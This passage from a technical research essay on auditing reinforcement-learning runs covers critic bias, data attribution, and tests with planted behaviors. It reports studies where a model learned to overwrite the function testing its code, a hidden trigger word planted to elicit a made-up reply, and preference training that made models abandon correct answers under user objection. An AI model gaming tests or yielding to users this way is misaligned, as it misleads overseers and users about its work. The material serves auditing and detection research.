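Even so, the final reward has almost no weight in the first token's advantage. With α = 0.05, that weight is about exp(−1/α) = exp(−20), or two billionths, regardless of response length. Almost all of the training signal for early tokens comes from the critic. The high score suggests that the critic's predictions were useful for mathematics, but it doesn't show which other behaviors they reinforced.

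Setting λ by length also adds a small complication, because later tokens determine the length. If long responses fail more often, failures get a higher λ than successes, which can bias the advantages even if the critic is exact.

A λ very close to 1 can still leave the critic with much of the weight. *Le Critique* (2026) compares λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 and warns that a coarse search could miss this range. At 0.999888, the reward has a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses a length-dependent λ with α = 0.4. An auditor should therefore calculate the reward's weight, λⁿ, instead of judging by λ.

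| Setting | Weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.95, 100 tokens | 0.006 |
| α = 0.05 (Yue and colleagues) | 0.000000002 |
| α = 0.4 (Qi and colleagues) | 0.08 |
| λ = 0.999888, 8,192 tokens (*Le Critique*) | 0.40 |
| λ = 1, any length | 1 |

In a controlled test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With a modified form of clipping, training was stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99. The critic was predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and limiting its output to that range restored stability. An auditor can easily check saved predictions for values outside the range, which are a warning sign.

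Collecting more rollouts doesn't remove a critic's bias. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches, where noise matters most. On mathematics, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 once batches reached about 1,000 rollouts, but only matched PPO with α = 0.5 and 1.5, which rely less on the critic. This fits their explanation that larger batches average out noise but not systematic errors. They also note that open-source developers had largely abandoned critics, although several recent methods have brought them back.

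Setting λ = 1 doesn't always make the critic neutral. When a crash cuts an episode short, some trainers substitute the critic's prediction for the missing reward, so the critic supplies the reward at any λ. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports faster learning and higher final success when such episodes were assigned a value of zero, though this penalizes whatever the agent was doing before the crash. The order of updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues compute advantages before updating the critic on the same batch, which avoids the memorization problem in the Stein control variates code.

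### How well critics judge partial responses

The size of these effects depends on how accurate critics are partway through a response. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO* by sampling 256 continuations from each step of a model's solutions and treating the continuations' success rate as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose to only 65% during training. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution, possibly because later text differed more from its training data.

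Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average reward of nine fresh continuations of each partial solution, which was within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine has a standard error of 0.17 when the true value is 0.5, so most of the partial solutions must have been almost certain either to succeed or to fail. The method also produced more accurate models than PPO.

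Standard measures had not revealed the critic's weakness. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in its targets that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure by separating easy prompts from hard ones, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones within a response. Qi and colleagues also found that when the targets contain the critic's own predictions, explained variance can approach 1 even if the critic predicts the actual reward badly.

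*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) uses the term "value flattening" for predictions that vary too little within a response. The critic that always predicts 0.3 is an extreme case. The paper checks for flattening by sampling continuations at 19 points along each of 64 responses.

Larger critics aren't necessarily more accurate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. The critics' errors were similar at every size and varied considerably between random seeds. The team then built a *generative critic*, a language model that reasons in writing about a partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. Its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. The team estimated the reference values from only 16 continuations per partial solution,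 so sampling noise accounts for up to 0.016 of both figures. GPT-5, prompted for the same task without further training, had an error of 0.129.

Picking the best of several candidate next segments is closer to what an advantage has to do.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

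Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and three runs, training with the generative critic gave 51.9% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for VC-PPO and 50.0% for GRPO. Shan and colleagues attribute the gain to more precise credit for each step. But they trained the policy with λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, so more accurate predictions should mainly have reduced noise. With λ below 1, the same ranking errors would have changed which steps the training reinforced.

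*Start Classifying* (2026) instead uses a *categorical critic*, which spreads probability over 101 possible values and predicts their average. The rest of PPO is unchanged. On partial solutions to AIME 2024 problems, again with 256 continuations as the reference, its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 19.4% lower than an ordinary critic's, and its calibration error was 18.4% lower. The ordinary critic's worst errors came from overrating partial solutions that were likely to fail. Average accuracy on five contest benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%.

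The paper also emphasizes that the categorical critic's advantages are more symmetric, but symmetry is a poor test of accuracy. The ordinary critic's advantages averaged +0.227 for correct responses and −0.597 for wrong ones, while the categorical critic's averaged +0.458 and −0.466. At λ = 1, an accurate critic's advantages average zero over all responses, so the two averages should be equal in size only if half the responses are correct. The ordinary critic's advantages would average zero if 72% were correct. As a model improves, the average for wrong responses should grow in size relative to the average for correct ones, even with a perfect critic, so part of the increasing asymmetry that the paper reports over training is expected.

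These experiments also used λ = 1, so the ordinary critic's errors were in a baseline. Those errors could still have done more than add noise, because the trainer took several steps on each batch, which made the later steps slightly off-policy.

### Recomputing advantages without the critic

To find out whether a critic reinforced a behavior, an auditor can compute the covariance score from the recorded advantages, then again from advantages that don't use the critic. This is the earlier split of the score applied to individual tokens, and it needs a token-level version of the formula. Let pₜ be the probability, given the text before token t, that the finished response will show the behavior. It starts at p(x) and ends at 1 or 0. If each context had its own parameters, the push on the behavior would be

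C = E[Σₜ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) · Âₜ].

Tokens that don't affect whether the behavior occurs contribute nothing. If a single token determines whether it occurs, such as the one that ends the response, only that token contributes. At λ = 1, the critic's predictions average out and the formula reduces to the covariance of behavior and reward.

Averaging the advantages over all of a response's tokens would be a mistake, even at λ = 1. If checking work improves the chance of success, an accurate critic raises its prediction after the check, which lowers the advantages of all the later tokens. The average would then understate how strongly training reinforced checking.

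The simplest replacement for Âₜ is the final reward minus the prompt's average reward. This needs no critic or checkpoint, and it is unbiased if the rollouts came from the policy being trained. It is noisy because luck later in the response affects the credit for every earlier token.

If the checkpoint and grader still exist, the auditor can instead sample several continuations from just before the behavior and several from just after it. The estimated advantage is the average reward after the behavior minus the average reward before it. Kazemnejad and colleagues compute advantages this way during training and show that the resulting gradient is unbiased with any number of continuations, even one. With nine continuations at each point, the estimate has a standard error of up to 0.24 for a single response, but only about 0.0075 when averaged over 1,000 responses, which takes 18,000 continuations.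 The auditor can also estimate pₜ by labeling continuations for the behavior, although estimates from so few at each point are rough and should come from a separate set.

*TPPO* (2026) makes a similar comparison without behavior labels. It compares the change in the critic's prediction between chosen points in a response with the change in the average reward of continuations from those points. The paper notes that this doesn't establish the sign of each token's change between the points, so an auditor should place them as close to the behavior as possible.

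| Example at λ = 0.95 | Score from recorded advantages | Score without the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping, with the reward 100 tokens away | 0.027 | 0 |
| Flattery as a sign of an easy prompt | 0.07 | 0 |

The developer would have to improve the critic or raise λ to remove the push in either example. If a real audit gave similar scores with and without the critic, the push would more likely have come from the reward. The auditor has to apply any rescaling of the advantages to both versions, as with the earlier split.

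An auditor can also recover the critic's predictions from saved advantages, even if nobody kept the critic, provided the log has the advantages from before any rescaling. By the definition of GAE, δₜ = Âₜ − λÂₜ₊₁, so the auditor can start from the final reward and work backward to find V(sₜ) at every token. Plotting these predictions around the behavior would show whether the critic's score jumped when the behavior appeared, and whether it fell back before the response ended.

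## Checking an audit against planted behaviors and retraining

Researchers can use two tests to check whether the scores and estimates described so far are correct. They can plant a behavior by secretly rewarding it in their own training run, then see whether the audit identifies the cause. Or they can use *leave-out retraining*, which means removing the suspected rollouts, training again, and seeing whether the behavior becomes rarer. Nobody appears to have published either test for a covariance or doubly robust audit of a language model. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to trace behaviors to individual training examples, which have had mixed success.

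### The push on a behavior and the rollouts that taught it

The covariance score measures how strongly a batch of rollouts pushed on a behavior. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to the model's later behavior. An auditor can have an accurate covariance score without knowing how much any one example contributed. For example, if ten thousand rollouts each pushed slightly toward flattery, the score could be accurate even though removing any one of them would have no measurable effect.

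Many attribution methods compare gradients. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapt one of the simplest, TracIn, to PPO. The auditor first chooses a target f, such as the log-probability of a flattering sentence, and computes its gradient ∇f. The next step is to compute how each rollout moved the weights, which in a plain policy-gradient update is η · A · ∇ log π(y | x). The rollout's score is the inner product of the two,

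η · A(x, y) · ⟨∇ log π(y | x), ∇f⟩,

added up over all the updates that used the rollout. Suppose a model had only two weights, a rollout moved them by 0.02 and 0.01, and f had slopes of 3 and −1 in those weights. The score would be 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. To first order, the scores of all the rollouts in an update add up to the change in f.

The covariance derivation assumes separate parameters and natural-gradient steps. Under those assumptions, a rollout's attribution score for the behavior rate on its own prompt is η · (b − p(x)) · A, which is the step size times the rollout's term in the covariance score. In a real network, weights are shared, so training on a rollout that doesn't show a behavior can also teach the model that behavior.

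Developers have used such scores to choose training data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) compares each rollout's gradient with the gradient from a set of solutions that people preferred, and drops the rollouts with negative scores. Models trained on the remaining rollouts were more accurate than models trained with ordinary PPO on nearly all the paper's tests. The scores are evidently useful for selecting data, but an auditor needs to know whether they identify the cause of a particular habit.

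### A hidden trigger with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests this with a planted behavior and a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. The behavior is to answer prompts that contain the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, each response had a 50% chance of being eligible for a bonus of 8, which it earned if it contained QZXBT.

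Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on ten examples of the trigger and its answer, so that GRPO had an existing behavior to reinforce.

The leave-out test used an earlier, closely matched setup, in which the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds. Retraining without the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, did not change the share on any seed. The boosted rollouts therefore caused part of the behavior, though the measurements are coarse, since 0.15 is only three prompts. On the first seed, the retrained model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of the prompts because of the warm-up.

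In the main setup, Nautiyal tested whether gradient methods could find the boosted rollouts. Each method ranked all the rollouts and selected its top n, where n is the number of rollouts that had received the bonus. The table gives the share of each method's selections that were correct.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that used the behavior as its target | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
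| Size of the gradient, ignoring the behavior | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size alone (second row) matched or beat them on two of the three seeds, even though it contains no information about the behavior. Nautiyal's explanation is that GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards vary, and the bonus made the rewards vary. If all four responses in a group contain QZXBT and two of them get the bonus, the advantages are +1 for those two and −1 for the others. The gradient can then be large, but it doesn't reinforce or suppress the behavior because every response shows it.

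Nautiyal also saved only one gradient per training step, so no method could distinguish rollouts within a step. Among the early steps in which the model learned anything, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance.

Nautiyal therefore computed a separate gradient for each response at step 100. The responses were new samples from the saved checkpoints, because the logs had kept only hashes (short codes computed from the text) of the original rollouts. A method's score was how often it ranked a response with QZXBT above one from the same group without it, so chance is 0.5. By step 100, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by average token log-probability alone scored 0.72 on the third seed, compared with 0.67 for the best targeted gradient method.

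After Nautiyal adjusted for this, the results varied by seed. The direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. For the second seed, drawing a new set of samples from the same checkpoint lowered the direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. An auditor with one run and one set of samples could have reached either conclusion.

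A token-level signal was more consistent. Nautiyal compared the gradient for producing QZXBT with a target built from places where the word occurs in real responses. The two had cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 on the three seeds. When the target came from an artificial reply that opened with the word, the similarity was near zero or negative. Gradients for the same token in similar contexts should be similar, so this result confirms only that the behavior has a detectable direction. It does not establish that anyone can use that direction to find the responsible rollouts.

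A covariance audit would probably find this planted behavior easily. Nautiyal notes that searching each rollout for QZXBT and multiplying the result by the rollout's advantage nearly reproduces the list of boosted rollouts. That product is the rollout's term in the covariance score before centering. Flattery has no such marker word, so finding the planted behavior would be little evidence that the audit can find flattery.

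### Effects beyond a single update

A rollout can affect the finished model long after the update that used it. Hu and colleagues avoided this by scoring records only within one round of PPO, meaning one batch and the updates on it. They worked mostly with small games, simulated driving and simulated robots. The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. In one grid game, the team compared these estimates with averages from repeated simulations and found that many had the wrong sign. An auditor might rank records in a similar way to decide where to look for critic errors.

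They also tracked how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the situation. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations. If language models learn this way, flattery would spread between unrelated prompts mainly early in a training run.

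When Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores and repeated a round from the same starting point, performance consistently improved. But they acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, because removing a record also changes the data the model collects afterward.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the missing counterfactual as the change in a target after removing one record from one update and letting the rest of training proceed. Removing the record means that later updates start from slightly different weights and that the changed model samples different rollouts. The second effect could matter a great deal for rare behaviors. If an early update raises a behavior's rate from 0.5% to 2%, the share of GRPO groups of eight rollouts that contain it rises from about 4% to 15%, so later updates have many more chances to reinforce it.

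Retraining for every record would be impossibly expensive, so the team estimates the effect by following the change in the weights, Δ, from one update to the next:

Δ_next = (I − ηH) · Δ + B · Δ_start.

Here I is the identity matrix, and H is the curvature of the training loss, which determines how a change in the weights changes the next gradient. Δ_start is the change in the model that sampled the current batch, and the matrix B describes how the resulting change in the data affects the update. The record's estimated effect is the inner product of Δ at the end of training with the target's gradient.

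Local scores can have the wrong sign over longer periods. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some records that helped stabilize the craft looked harmful based on the next update alone, but improved the policy several rounds later. Local scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

To test the estimates, the team trained two simulated walking robots for two rounds of PPO. They chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each subset, using newly sampled rollouts. That made 3,200 retrainings per seed for each robot. Removing single records would have been too noisy, because one record changes the policy much less than random variation between retrainings does.

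| Method | Rank correlation with retraining, Ant | Rank correlation with retraining, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, later updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, later updates and later sampling | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than the simpler method, but a correlation of 0.2 is still low. Some of the shortfall probably comes from noise that remains after averaging 32 retrainings, which would keep the correlation below 1 even if the scores were perfect. Including later sampling made almost no difference here. It did help in a grid game where the team could remove single records, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69, while TracIn reached 0.54.

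The covariance score is also local. It measures how strongly a single training step reinforced or suppressed a behavior, but adding up the scores over a run doesn't show how much of the final behavior each step caused.

### Behaviors spread across the data

Some behaviors come from an identifiable part of the training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), studies a case in preference training, where the model learns from a fixed set of response pairs. After this training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

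Their method uses the network's internal activations instead of gradients. For each of 150 such requests, they subtracted the average activations for the old model's refusal from those for the new model's answer. They then averaged these differences into one direction, called a probe. They did the same subtraction for the accepted and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how similar the difference was to the probe. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe methods approximate a more elaborate method based on influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving out a training example.

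Retraining confirmed the ranking. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs cut the harmful behavior by 63%, and swapping their accepted and rejected labels cut it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out data from the four most problematic cut the behavior by 84%. Once the team had built the probe, scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. An auditor could try the same approach on RL logs by comparing high- and low-advantage responses to each prompt, but this is untested.

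The method failed on another behavior in a later model from the same family. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs included a factual correction by the user, and none of those showed the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 pairs chosen with a probe had little effect.

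The training data still caused the behavior. In half of the dataset, a large model had written all the accepted responses and a small one all the rejected ones. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. The large model gave in to users far more often than the small one, and the trained model learned this difference from responses on other topics.

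A covariance audit would miss such a cause. If no rollout shows the behavior, every label is 0, so the score is also 0, no matter how much the behavior increases elsewhere. The behavior's rate also stayed about the same during the RL stage that followed, so an auditor with only the RL logs would be looking at the wrong stage of training.

Success on a planted behavior doesn't guarantee success on natural ones. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples and retrained the model.

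| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Chosen at random | 13.9% |
| Chosen by a gradient method | 12.2% |
| Chosen by a probe | 2.7% |
| Chosen by a language-model judge | 0% |

The same methods mostly failed on habits that OLMo 3 showed after ordinary fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples rarely worked better than removing examples at random, except for refusals. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold text. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits and that almost any assistant-like data brought them out.

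### Planted rewards in reinforcement learning

Researchers can test an audit of RL by planting a reward for a chosen behavior. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 study, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. Without any warm-up, the model went from cheating this way 0.09% of the time to 79% after 200 steps of GRPO. The rate stayed near zero when the loophole was absent.

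The study then dropped every cheating rollout before it could affect an update. This reduced the final rate to 0.9%, so nearly all of the behavior had come from training on those rollouts. The remainder probably came from correct solutions that also tried to replace the test function. These kept their rewards and became more common. Leave-out retraining can therefore understate how much the reward favors closely related behaviors, unless the auditor labels those too.

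Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, go further and plant a reward of known size. A language model grades each response, and the trainer adds 0.5 if the response shows a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. The log keeps the clean grade and the bonus separately. If b marks the feature exactly, the covariance score before any rescaling should be

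Cov(b, clean grade) + 0.5 · p(1 − p).

The second term is 0.005 when 1% of responses show the feature and 0.125 when half do. An auditor who sees only the total reward could check an estimate against these values, although Wang and colleagues did not run this test.

They planted four features in each of two datasets, and six of the eight became common, between steps 68 and 478. Features that already accompanied good answers tended to spread earlier, as the first term would predict. The team suspects that the other two were too rare for the model to discover, which fits the second term. These two are useful test cases because training did not make them common even though the reward favored them.

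The experiments also show that ordinary logs can be enough to find planted rewards. A language-model agent read the prompts, responses and total scores from different stages of each run, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates of when the six features took hold were off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six features.

### Proposed controls for an audit

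These results suggest four controls for a covariance or doubly robust audit, but nobody has tested whether passing all four makes an audit of a large run reliable.

The first is a placebo behavior, a habit that the reward has no plausible reason to favor. It should be about as common as the audited behavior and occur on similar prompts, in responses of similar length. An auditor could compute the covariance score for a hundred such habits and check whether the audited behavior's score stands out. Shuffling the labels among responses to the same prompt is easier, but it only tests whether the score could have arisen by chance. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* shows the difference in an experiment on suppressing reward hacking by steering what a model learns. In an easy setting, a direction based on vampires and werewolves eliminated the cheating just as well as the relevant direction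 did, while a random direction left a cheating rate of 9.4%. With only the random control, the effect would have looked specific to the relevant direction. Nautiyal's result suggests a further comparison with the average size of the advantages at each step, which doesn't use the labels.

The second control is a planted behavior whose effect on reward is known, and BehaviorTrace's random bonus is a convenient way to create one. If QZXBT has no other effect on reward, it adds 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the average reward during the first 200 steps and nothing afterward. A doubly robust estimate should recover both values. At least one planted behavior should lack a marker word, because a word search would find the marker too easily. The auditor should also plant a behavior that is too rare to spread, to check for false alarms. A developer could run these tests in a smaller copy of the audited run, which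 would test the method but not every condition of the original.

Third, the auditor needs several seeds. The three reductions in Nautiyal's leave-out test average 0.27, but a 95% interval based on the variation between them runs from about 0.01 to 0.53. Even under identical settings, the planted behavior's final rates in the main setup were 100%, 40% and 70%. For each seed, the auditor also needs to retrain with the same number of rollouts removed at random. If repeating the audited run would take too much compute, the auditor can still use several seeds for the planted runs and draw more than one set of fresh samples from each checkpoint.

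The last control is to check labels by hand. In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing rollouts flagged by a 90%-accurate detector still left an average cheating rate of 15%, and one of three runs learned the loophole. Covariance scores are less sensitive to random errors like these, but not to errors related to the reward.

Checking a detector for a rare behavior requires reading many rollouts. If an auditor reads 300 unflagged rollouts and finds no missed cases, up to 1% of unflagged rollouts could still be missed cases. If the detector correctly flags 2% of rollouts, it could therefore be missing a third of all cases. The people who check the labels shouldn't know the rewards, since a high score could influence their judgment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a related practice. Its developers searched between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions every one to three days for signs of grader exploits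 and other faults, and confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.
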